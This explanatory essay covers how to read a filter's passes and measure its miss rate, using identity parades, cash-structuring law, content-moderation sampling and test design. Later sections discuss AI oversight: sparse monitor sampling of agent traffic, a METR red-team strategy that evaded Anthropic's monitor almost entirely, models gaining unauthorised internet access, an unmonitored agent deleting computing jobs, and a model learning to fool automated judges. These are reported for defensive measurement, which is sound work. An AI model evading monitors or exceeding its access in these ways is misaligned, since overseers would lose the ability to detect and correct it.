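If one identity parade in 100 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. All ten would pick a guilty suspect only about once in 690 fair parades, but in 35% of biased ones. Unanimity among ten witnesses therefore points to bias, and because a biased parade provides no evidence of guilt, the chance of guilt falls back towards its starting point of 50%. If witnesses in a biased parade were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would eventually rise again as more witnesses agreed.

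Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a rule of this kind. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital crimes, acquitted defendants whom the judges unanimously found guilty. With plausible error rates, this rule would have made wrongful convictions rarer.

A set of filters can also fail together, because an attacker has tested the attack against all of them or because they share a weakness. Suppose 1% of attacks are adapted to every filter in a set and always pass. Other attacks have a 1% chance of passing each filter, honest items have a 99% chance, and the filters' errors are otherwise independent. One approval divides the odds of attack by about 50, and two divide them by about 97. A third doesn't lower them further, because nearly all the remaining attacks are adapted. More approvals slowly raise the odds again, since honest items sometimes fail and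 adapted attacks never do. Ten approvals divide the original odds by about 90, and 50 approvals divide them by only about 61.

This decline is much slower than in the identity parade. Witnesses make so many mistakes that ten of them rarely agree, but an honest item has a 90% chance of passing ten of these filters. Unanimous approval is suspicious only if honest items would rarely get it. Gunn and colleagues suggest that systems with such hidden failures should also reject evidence that is too consistent, but a mail filter that did so would block most honest mail. They make a similar point about casinos, which would soon have no customers if they ejected everyone on a winning streak.

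Repeated approvals from a filter can also move the odds further than unanimous witnesses can. A biased identity parade is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so unanimity can only return the odds of guilt to where they started. In the filter example, only attackers benefit from the hidden failure, so about 460 approvals would be enough to raise the odds of attack above their starting point.

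Gunn and colleagues' last example does involve an adversary. Some cryptographic systems repeatedly test whether a number is prime, and each round catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the chance of error to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But after the test program has been in memory for a month, there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a hardware error has made it approve every number, and more rounds cannot remove that risk. Gunn and colleagues also warn against using the share of primes among random numbers as the starting probability if an adversary may have chosen the number. They ask instead how likely a non-prime chosen by the adversary is to pass, which is the miss rate for adaptive attacks.

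### Just under $10,000

American law makes it a crime to pass one kind of filter on purpose. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, under rules dating back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. They filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to a congressional letter quoted by the law firm Orrick (2026). A deposit of $9,500 needs no report. Splitting a larger sum into deposits of that size to avoid the report is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986 in response to drug money laundering.

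The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies only to people who split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The money doesn't have to come from a crime. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

The Supreme Court considered how much purpose prosecutors must prove in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack and came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and lent him a limousine to visit the banks. When Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report cash transactions over $10,000, he bought cheques for less than that amount, each from a different bank.

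He admitted avoiding the reports but said he hadn't known this was illegal. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew, because the law at the time punished only "willful" violations. The majority wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The dissenters replied that splitting up tens of thousands of dollars to get around a known reporting duty is hardly innocuous.

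Congress sided with the dissenters within the year. *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, explains that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision, and that Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994. The government must still prove that the defendant split the transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones and intended to avoid the report, but it no longer has to prove that the defendant knew splitting was a crime.

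A pattern of deposits can be enough to prove that intent. In *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a New York police officer who had deposited $258,100 in cash in 32 transactions over less than four months. None was above $10,000, and 23 were between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days he deposited exactly $9,000 at each of three banks. Nobody claimed the money came from a crime. He had apparently been keeping it out of reach of a man who was suing him, and the deposits began in the month the lawsuit ended.

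The trial judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict for lack of evidence that MacPherson knew about the reports, but the Second Circuit restored the verdict. It said a jury could infer both knowledge and intent from his willingness to sacrifice "efficiency and convenience" by making so many small deposits. The bank had also filed reports on four of his earlier large withdrawals, probably filing at least one of those reports in front of him. The court decided only that a reasonable jury could convict on this evidence.

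The opinion contrasts his case with an earlier one in which a teller told a man with $16,700 that a deposit over $10,000 would require a "form". He deposited $3,000 and brought in the rest in small amounts over the next two days. Another appeals court found no evidence that he meant to deprive the government of anything, because nobody had told him what the form was for. In *United States v. Beidler* (1997), the defendant admitted splitting deposits to avoid the report, but said he was worried about small-town gossip.

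### Whose money the government took

The government can also seize structured money without convicting anyone. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a random sample of such cases from 2012 to 2014. According to the resulting report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), auditors had enough information to judge the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was involved in any illegal activity besides the alleged structuring. IRS investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

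TIGTA read interview records from 229 cases, and in 166 of them (72%), the owner admitted deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. In these cases, a series of narrow passes was good evidence of intent to stay under the line but poor evidence of other crimes. Some owners may have evaded taxes without being caught, and TIGTA thought many of the patterns might indicate this. But the investigators had picked these accounts because they looked suspicious, so people who make only one or two narrow deposits are probably even less likely to be hiding a crime.

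Many owners had ordinary reasons for staying under the threshold. Some had insurance that limited how much cash they could carry or keep. Others said bank staff had advised them to do it, or that they wanted to avoid fees or paperwork. But in 39 cases, the owners said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government.

The IRS had stopped most seizures of this kind in October 2014. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of its investigation division replied that the programme had never broken the law, which does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was right about the statute, but the programme's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises.

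Regulators have since told banks to read less into a narrow pass. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, and bank regulators, says transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require a bank to report a customer as suspicious. The bank needs reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the cash report. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury official had said that reporting legitimate businesses for structuring was an inefficient and unnecessary use of time and money.

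### What an honest party would have no reason to do

The Second Circuit's reasoning suggests a general test for intent. MacPherson's trips to three banks took extra time, and the obvious benefit was staying under the reporting threshold. A change that makes sense only as a way of passing the filter is good evidence of tailoring, especially if it takes extra effort. It is stronger evidence of an attack when honest people would have little reason to do the same.

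Repeated narrow passes can occur without any intent to evade. A shop that takes in about $9,500 a week and deposits it every Friday makes 52 deposits a year just under the reporting threshold without tailoring any of them. They all have the same innocent cause, so they are no more independent than repeated blocks on one user's account. A shop that takes in $19,000 a week and always splits it into two equal deposits would give better evidence of intent.

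Raising the reporting threshold could also separate tailored deposits from ordinary ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000, and PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds in September 2026. The shop that takes in $9,500 a week would have no reason to change its deposits after such an increase, while a person who had been splitting larger sums could start depositing up to $30,000 at a time.

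Honest people also adapt to filters, because false alarms hurt them. The publisher of a newsletter that lands in spam folders has good reason to reword the subject line, remove some links and test the result until it gets through. In the table of scores, the filter blocks 1,000 of the 100,000 honest messages. If all their senders edit them until they just pass, the number of honest messages scoring between 4 and 5 doubles to 2,000. The likelihood ratio of a narrow pass then falls from 89 to 44.5, even if every attacker also stops at the threshold. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a narrow pass is an attack falls from about 8% to about 4%. Half of the honest messages in that band are now tailored to the filter. A filter with more false alarms gives more honest people a reason to tailor their messages, so tailoring becomes weaker evidence of an attack.

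The way a sender changes a message can reveal more about his intent than the fact that he changed it. A newsletter publisher might delete the name of a drug that triggers the filter. A spammer who sells the drug needs readers to see the name, so he misspells it or hides it in a picture. Few honest senders would disguise the content that triggers a filter instead of removing it, and few honest developers would sign other people's programs as the certificate sellers did. But some would have innocent reasons. For example, a clinic might misspell a drug's name because filters keep blocking its letters to patients.

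Such exceptions matter a great deal if attacks are rare. Take the earlier example of a million items in which 100 of the 1,000 attacks are adaptive, and 99 of those pass. Suppose a reviewer finds signs of tailoring in 90% of the adaptive attacks that pass, in none of the naive ones, and in 1% of the honest items that pass:

| | Adaptive attacks | Naive attacks | Honest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 99 | 9 | 989,010 |
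| Passed with signs of tailoring | 89 | 0 | 9,890 |

The signs are strong evidence, raising the chance that a passed item is an attack from 1 in 9,160 to about 1 in 112. But a defender who punished the sender of every item that looks tailored would still punish about 111 honest senders for every attacker. Even if most honest parties don't produce these signs, it doesn't follow that an honest party would have no reason to. For at least half of the items that look tailored to be attacks, no more than about one honest item in 11,000 could show the same signs.

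The harm from a wrong suspicion depends on what the defender does next. A bank that asks a customer about a run of $9,500 deposits does little harm if the customer has a good answer. In the cases TIGTA reviewed, investigators had already seized the money before 210 of the 229 interviews. In 54 cases, owners gave explanations, such as an insurance limit, that TIGTA considered reasonable and that agents could often have checked. TIGTA found evidence that agents had considered the explanations in only 11 of those cases. It didn't recommend interviewing every owner before a seizure, since some would move the money. From June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back.

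## How can a defender find out how many attacks got through?

Defenders usually find out whether an item was an attack only if their filter flagged it, because nobody checks the items it approved. In the example with 100 adaptive attacks among 1,000, a defender who examined every flagged item would find 892 attacks, 891 of them naive. Adaptive attacks would seem to be about 0.1% of all attacks, when they are actually 10% of all attacks and 92% of those that got through.

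The defender can't work out the miss rate or the base rate from those 892 attacks without knowing how many other attacks passed.

### Learning only from what the filter caught

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes depend on the judges' choices and are not a random sample. A filter has the problem in reverse, because the defender learns about the items it stopped but not about those it released.

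Retraining the filter on flagged items makes this worse. The new version is trained on 891 naive attacks and one adaptive attack, so it improves mainly at catching naive attacks, which the filter already did well. If it then catches every naive attack and misses every adaptive one, it will miss only one of the 892 attacks in the defender's collection, or about 0.1%, while its real miss rate is 10%.

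The damage is greater if the defender also trains a new filter on approved items as examples of honest ones. SpamAssassin did this when it automatically learned from spam carrying the forged Habeas mark. Suppose all 100 adaptive attacks share a trick that no honest item uses. The defender would label 99 of them honest, so the new filter would learn that an item using the trick has a 1% chance of being an attack, when the true chance is 100%.

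Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases more defendants, so more outcomes are known. A computer model can pick the riskiest of the defendants that judge released and detain them until it is as strict as another judge, and the researchers compare the results. A mail filter could do something similar by applying a stricter threshold to a random tenth of messages. If the usual threshold is 5 and the stricter one is 3, staff would learn how many attacks score between 3 and 5, but not how many score below 3.

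*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) identifies this gap as a general problem. The usual statistical corrections assume that every case has some chance of being labelled, but cases that look obvious to the decision-maker are never labelled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that if the decision-maker also used unrecorded information, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. A defender can avoid both problems by giving every approved item a known chance of review.

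### Reading a random sample

Suppose a share *p* of approved items are attacks, and staff review *n* approved items chosen at random. The chance that they find no attacks is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the defender finds no attacks in *n* reviews, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

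In the example, 1 in 9,160 approved items was an attack. To rule out a rate that high, a defender would have to review about 27,500 approved items (3 × 9,160) and find no attacks. At a minute each, that is more than 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. Even if the filter were as good as its test results suggested, with a rate of 1 in 98,900, the defender would have a 24% chance of finding at least one attack in the sample, and would then need a larger sample to tell the two rates apart.

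The review also gives an upper bound on the miss rate. An attack rate below 1 in 9,160 among approved items means fewer than 108 of the roughly 989,000 approved items are attacks. If staff have also confirmed 892 attacks among the flagged items, the miss rate is below 108 ÷ (108 + 892), or 10.8%.

OpenAI uses samples of this kind to measure how often its models misbehave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports production rates for 19 categories of failure, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A language model judges the conversations. The rates describe the whole deployed system, including its safeguards, so they measure the failures that got past those safeguards.

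People outside the company can't see those conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They had each model write a new final answer in about 100,000 of them. For three recent models, the resulting rates were on average within a factor of about three of the production rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. WildChat is also too old to contain attempts to get around today's filters, so it is probably more useful for studying ordinary failures than adaptive attacks.

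Random samples are poor at finding very rare events. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to the internet during tests. It found four incidents, one of which happened in January but did not come to light until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If those incidents filled ten transcripts, a random sample would have needed about a quarter of the whole collection to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. Anthropic instead used an automated search that picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Such a search can find more incidents, but it is also a filter, and its miss rate is unknown.

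### Looking harder where attacks are likelier

Staff can get more information from the same number of reviews by oversampling items that look risky. Suppose a second risk score puts about 5% of the approved items in a high-risk group, which contains 86 of the 108 attacks. Staff review 10,000 items from each group:

| | High-risk group | Other approved items |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 50,000 | 939,118 |
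| Attacks | 86 | 22 |
| Items reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacks found, on average | 17.2 | 0.23 |
| Attacks that each find represents | 5 | about 94 |

The last row corrects for the uneven sampling. Staff reviewed one in five high-risk items, so each attack they found there counts as five. On average, this gives the correct total, 108. A plain random sample would need about 43,000 reviews to be equally precise, so using the risk score cuts the number of reviews by more than half.

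Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, which is also where adaptive attackers would want their attacks to be placed. If all 99 adaptive attacks that passed also fooled the second score, 10,000 reviews of the low-risk group would have a 35% chance of finding none of them. A defender who reviewed only the high-risk group would always miss all 99. Even if the reviews of the low-risk group find no attacks, it could still contain about 280.

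Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an item's chance of selection depends on its views and risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

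Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues varied how strongly the score affected selection. Moderate use narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, but raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use. A few low-scoring violations then counted for so much that finding one more or one fewer changed the estimate substantially.

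User reports can't replace such a sample. At Pinterest, the share of views that went to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report content they were looking for.

### Estimates that organisations publish or use

YouTube publishes an estimate of how much forbidden content gets past its defences. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube takes a sample of views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. The NZ Herald reported a rate of 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017. YouTube (2021) reported that the rate had fallen to between 0.16% and 0.18% by late 2020.

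In the same announcement, YouTube said that its automated systems detected 94% of violating content. That figure leaves out violations that nobody found, so it doesn't measure how much of all violating content the systems catch. The share of views is better evidence because reviewers also see videos that nobody had flagged, but it changes with the rules. A stricter gambling policy in early 2025 raised it slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

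Tax authorities have a similar problem because they mostly audit returns that look suspicious. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits some returns at random. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that selects suspicious returns, so the formula isn't based only on audits of returns it selected.

Anthropic samples its staff's use of its models, but mostly to decide what an automated monitor will read. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor that reads a quarter of the actions taken through Anthropic's most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the cybersecurity incidents behind a later increase in Anthropic's risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If each exchange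 is sampled independently at that rate, the monitor has only an 18% chance of reading any part of an incident that takes 100 exchanges.

Researchers then read about 50 cases a week, but these are the ones the monitors rated most concerning, so they reveal little about the miss rate. Anthropic's staff also spent tens of hours checking the systems that monitor training and score behaviour tests. They chose some of those transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's score, and saw few important misses. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out rare failures. If staff spent 20 hours on random transcripts at five minutes each, they read 240, and even finding no misses would rule out only miss rates above 1.25%.

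OpenAI has acknowledged a similar limit in monitoring its own agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses in open-ended real use.

### When the reviewer is wrong

All these estimates assume that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the upper bound from a clean sample doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 9,160 takes about 55,000 reviews. If an attack always fools them, no number of reviews will reveal it. For example, a forged invoice that looks exactly like a supplier's real one could fool a careful reviewer, who would have to telephone the supplier to learn it was fake.

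Reviewers also raise false alarms, and these matter more when attacks are rare. A reviewer who wrongly condemns one honest item in 1,000 would report about nine false attacks for every real one at a rate of 1 in 9,160. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate − reviewer's false alarm rate) ÷ (reviewer's catch rate − reviewer's false alarm rate)

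If reviewers flag 0.19% of items as violations, catch 90% of real violations and wrongly flag 0.1% of honest items, the true violation rate is (0.19 − 0.1) ÷ (90 − 0.1), or about 0.1%. Just over half of the flagged items were therefore honest. For a rare attack, it is usually better to have someone recheck each flagged item than to rely on this correction, because a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly change the result.

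Language models have made it much cheaper to label large samples. Pinterest's system can label over a million items a day, and each label costs about 95% less than human review. People check a random subset of the labels. However, a model reviewer may share the filter's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found that a model trained against one automated judge also became better at fooling three others.

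### Planting test attacks

Defenders can measure a filter's miss rate directly by sending their own attacks through it. This takes far fewer items than random review because every planted item is an attack. If the filter catches all of 300 planted attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for attacks of that kind is about 1%, by the rule of three.

Planted attacks also test the whole route from the filter to the person who reads its alarms. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for 11 months. Weekly planted requests would probably have revealed this within days. After discovering the gap, Anthropic said that similar problems were now more likely, according to The Next Web.

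A later stage can also discard attacks that an earlier one caught. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a second stage in Anthropic's monitoring that cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but discarded most of the real problems in two tests. If a first stage catches 95% of planted attacks and a second keeps 40% of those, staff will see only 38% of the planted attacks.

The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. In the running example, planting 1,000 naive attacks would give a miss rate of 1%, although the real miss rate is 10.8%. Anthropic's April 2026 report shows how large the difference can be. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring. The table compares some of the results with those for other test material:

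| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Monitor flagged 100% |
| Anthropic's internal test set, placed after 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless text | Monitor flagged 87% |
| Ten attack strategies that took METR moderate effort | About 7.5 mostly failed to get past |
| METR's best strategy | Monitor flagged about 0% |

A defender who planted only the synthetic transcripts would have concluded that the monitor missed almost nothing. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find and use the most serious weaknesses unless someone gives them the details, so the 0% result may not describe ordinary use. But only the 0% result, not the 100% result, describes what an informed attacker could do.

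To get a realistic estimate of how often a filter misses adaptive attacks, a defender should let testers see the filter's responses and keep trying. The defender can then report the miss rate for different amounts of effort, such as one hour and 30 hours, but still won't know how many real attackers try that hard.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Defenders can use the same method, called capture–recapture, if they have two ways of detecting attacks, such as the mail filter and a team that investigates employee reports.

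The share of the second detector's attacks that the first also caught is an estimate of the first detector's catch rate. Dividing the number of attacks the first caught by that rate gives the total:

estimated attacks = (caught by first × caught by second) ÷ caught by both

Suppose the filter catches 892 attacks, employees report 500, and 446 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 892 × 500 ÷ 446 = 1,000 attacks, so the filter missed about 108. The employees' reports must include messages that reached an inbox, and the filter must not stop employees from seeing and reporting the messages it blocks. Blocked messages could, for example, go to a folder that employees read.

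This works only if an attack that evades one detector is no more likely to evade the other. Suppose employees report half of the 900 naive attacks but only one of the 100 adaptive ones, because those look convincing to people too. They report 451 attacks, and about 446 of these are also on the filter's list. The estimate falls to 902. The defender would conclude that the filter had missed about ten attacks when it had missed 108. *If attackers fit their attacks to both detectors, capture–recapture gives too low a number.*

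The estimate is too high if each detector tends to catch attacks the other misses. If employees reported half of the naive attacks and 90 of the adaptive ones, the estimate would be about 1,080. That error is safer than an underestimate, and in this case it is smaller. A defender should therefore choose a second detector that relies on something the attacker can't easily change, such as whether money went missing. Damage can reveal attacks that every monitor missed, but only after it has happened. According to rud.is, Anthropic staff didn't discover that some agents were running without monitoring until one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake.

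### Setting a base rate

Advertising, password theft and forged invoices need separate base rates, as do messages from strangers and from established suppliers, because a single rate for everything that reaches a filter hides important differences. Dobi and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample or the rate for a similar threat. One large random sample can then provide rates for many channels, if it includes enough attacks from each.

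The defender also needs separate rates for naive and adaptive attacks. Flagged items give a good estimate of the number of naive attacks. If the filter catches 99% of them and has caught 891, the estimate is 900. This method is much less reliable for adaptive attacks. If the filter catches 1% of them and has caught one, the estimate is 100, but by chance it could easily have caught none or three, which would make the estimate zero or 300. The defender has to combine this weak evidence with random reviews, investigations of damage and knowledge of who would gain from an attack. If a review of n items finds no adaptive attacks, the defender should give the rate as a range from zero to 3/n, not as zero.

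The next table applies the example's pass rates to two invented email channels. Naive attacks pass 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks and honest messages pass 99% of the time.

| | First-time senders | Established suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive attacks per million messages | 10,000 | 10 |
| Adaptive attacks per million messages | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of attack before filtering | 1 in 99 | 1 in 9,090 |
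| Chance that an approved message is an attack | 1 in 4,930 | 1 in 9,990 |

First-time senders are about 92 times as likely as other senders to send an attack, but their approved messages are only about twice as likely to be attacks. This is because the filter removes nearly all the naive attacks and leaves the adaptive ones, which are equally common in both groups. A defender who doesn't know the rate of adaptive attacks can't tell how safe an approved message is, even with a very accurate estimate of the overall attack rate.

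These rates can change once attackers learn about the filter. Suppose 100 of the 900 naive attackers in the running example learn to evade it. The base rate stays at 1 in 1,000, but the number of attacks that pass rises from 108 to 206, and the chance that an approved item is an attack rises from 1 in 9,160 to about 1 in 4,800. Meanwhile, the number of blocked attacks falls from 892 to 794, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The defender should therefore take a new sample after publishing details of the filter or learning that a way around it is circulating.

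## Which filter designs keep a pass informative?

A pass stays informative only if the filter still separates attacks from honest items after attackers have studied it. Economists have worked out how much such a filter should rely on evidence that people can manipulate.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision-maker should commit in advance to weighting manipulable data less than seems best once the data arrive. One of their examples is a shopping site that judges products by their ratings. Some sellers buy fake reviews, and they buy more when more depends on the ratings.

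In a simple version of the model, sellers differ in true quality and in how readily they cheat:

displayed rating = true quality + weight × readiness to cheat

The site estimates quality by multiplying the displayed rating by the weight it has chosen. If quality and readiness to cheat are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then:

average squared error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

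The term (1 − weight)² comes from discounting real differences in quality, and weight⁴ comes from fake reviews.

| What the site does | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores ratings | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts ratings as if nobody cheated | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps re-estimating the weight from new data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A defender who retrains a filter whenever attackers change their methods is re-estimating. Starting from a weight of 1, the site would move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68. That weight makes the best use of the ratings the site receives, but a lower weight would improve the ratings themselves by reducing fake reviews. Cutting the weight from 0.682 to 0.672 adds about 0.0004 to the error because the site underuses its data, but removes about 0.0064 because there are fewer fake reviews.

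The site has to keep the weight on ratings at 0.59, even though a higher one will look better. At 0.59 there are fewer fake reviews, so the best weight now seems to be 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the error to 0.26 at first, but the error would rise to 0.37 once sellers responded. Frankel and Kartik point out that a firm with many competitors may be unable to keep the lower weight, because it would lose out to rivals that used the data fully.

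In this example, most of the improvement comes from allowing for manipulation at all. Committing to a lower weight reduces the remaining error by only about 9%. The result also depends on sellers differing in how much they cheat, because if they all inflated their ratings equally, the site could subtract the inflation.

The right weight falls quickly as manipulation gets easier. If the same weight produced ten times as much cheating, re-estimating would give a weight of 0.20, and the best weight to commit to would be 0.16. SpamAssassin removed forgeable rules, reducing their weight to zero, because spammers could copy those signs with almost no effort.

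### A stricter standard, with some chance below it

A filter usually has to approve or reject an item rather than estimate its quality. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) derive the best test for such decisions when people can falsify its inputs at a cost. Their main example is a carmaker that programs its cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. They find that the regulator should require a cleaner reading than the legal limit, but also randomly approve some of the cars that fail to meet that stricter standard.

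One of their numerical illustrations shows why. Suppose cars are spread evenly over a scale from −3 (very dirty) to 2 (very clean), and 0 just meets the legal limit. Raising a car's reading by *d* points costs the maker 1.3 × *d* ÷ (1 + *d*), where approval is worth 1. A maker falsifies whenever that pays. The formula then gives these pass rates for three possible tests:

| Test | Legal cars that pass | Illegal cars that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
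|---|---|---|---|
| Approve readings of 0 or more | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Approve only readings of 2 | 100% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Approve readings of 2, and some lower ones at random | 100% | 2.6% | 0.026 |

With the obvious standard of 0, makers profit from falsifying even the dirtiest car's reading. A standard of 2 makes falsifying too expensive for the dirtiest cars, but not for those closer to the limit. For a car just below the limit, reaching 2 costs about 0.87, which leaves a profit of 0.13. If the regulator approves 13% of cars with readings just below the limit anyway, the maker gains nothing by falsifying. The chance of approval falls to 2.5% for a car at −1 and to zero below about −1.33.

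Makers of legal cars with true readings below 2 have to exaggerate those readings to be sure of passing, so part of the burden falls on honest makers. The design also depends on indifferent makers choosing what suits the regulator, though the regulator can adjust the chances slightly to encourage this.

The regulator must also know how much falsifying costs. If the factor in the formula is 1.2 instead of 1.3, falsifying is worthwhile for practically every illegal car, and the regulator learns nothing from a pass. As falsifying gets cheaper, even the best test has to reject more legal cars. It approves 80% of them with a factor of 1, but only 8% with a factor of 0.1. If falsifying is free, the regulator can learn something only by detecting the falsification.

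Random approval is a reasonable concession if a borderline item does little harm, like a car slightly over an emissions limit. It may be unacceptable if one approved attack could be catastrophic. A request for help with a weapon may fall just short of a classifier's standard and still do enormous damage, so approving 13% of such requests to discourage disguise could be worse than blocking a larger number of honest requests. Attackers must also be unable to retry, because five independent tries raise a 13% chance of approval to about half.

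### Why the filter can't simply distrust what passes

If passing a filter has become evidence of an attack, the defender can start penalising a pass, but attackers can adapt. Suppose half of all attackers carry some optional mark of trust, but only a tenth of honest senders do. The mark has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of an attack, so the filter starts penalising it. Attackers then drop the mark, and the penalty falls only on honest senders. The mark is now a sign of honesty, but if the filter starts rewarding it, attackers will use it again. If adding or removing the mark takes no effort or money, the situation is stable only when attackers carry it as often as honest senders do and the filter ignores it.

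If bots solved a website's CAPTCHAs more often than people did, admitting only visitors who failed would lead to the same result, because bots can easily fail on purpose.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models this problem for airport screening. The screener commits to a random mixture of checks for each category of passenger. The attacker observes the mixture, then chooses when to arrive, which category to pose as and which weapon to bring. The screener's best strategy minimizes the harm from the attacker's most damaging choice.

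Suppose staff can inspect 10% of incoming programs, and half of the programs are signed. If staff inspect only signed programs, they can check 20% of those, but attackers will send unsigned ones and avoid inspection. If signed and unsigned attacks are equally harmful and equally likely to be caught when inspected, staff should inspect 10% of each kind.

Distrusting requests that pass a filter is a more stable policy when passing is the only way to reach the model. An attacker who must get past a jailbreak classifier gains nothing by failing, so the company can review approved requests more closely without driving attackers to another route. But every request that reaches the model has passed, so reviewers can't use the pass to tell those requests apart. If the filter blocks a larger share of honest requests than of attacks, the company should repair or remove it.

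Brown and colleagues also allow for characteristics that an attacker can't choose, such as a risk level assigned by the authorities. Screening people differently based on these characteristics can still work, because the attacker can't avoid it by posing as someone else.

### Signs that are hard to fake

Malware authors can easily add harmless material to a program, but removing the parts that do the damage may stop it from working. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that inserting content into malicious PDF files lowered one detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. The malicious content was still there, but the additions outweighed it in the score.

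*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two detector designs that can keep a pass informative. One uses only features that are hard for an attacker to change. The other uses features that an attacker can only increase, and guarantees that an increase never lowers the suspicion score. A detector with that guarantee is called monotone.

Microsoft began using monotone models in its antivirus service in late 2018. These models disregard any feature that suggests a file is safe, including a valid signature, which helps against signed malware such as the LockerGoga ransomware. They catch less malware overall than ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocks malware that nothing else in the system catches.

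Making a detector monotone can substantially reduce its accuracy. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 5% of naive attacks and 95% of attacks padded with harmless code, while a monotone one misses 18% of both. A defender who could use only one would let fewer attacks through with the monotone detector if more than about 14% of attacks were padded.

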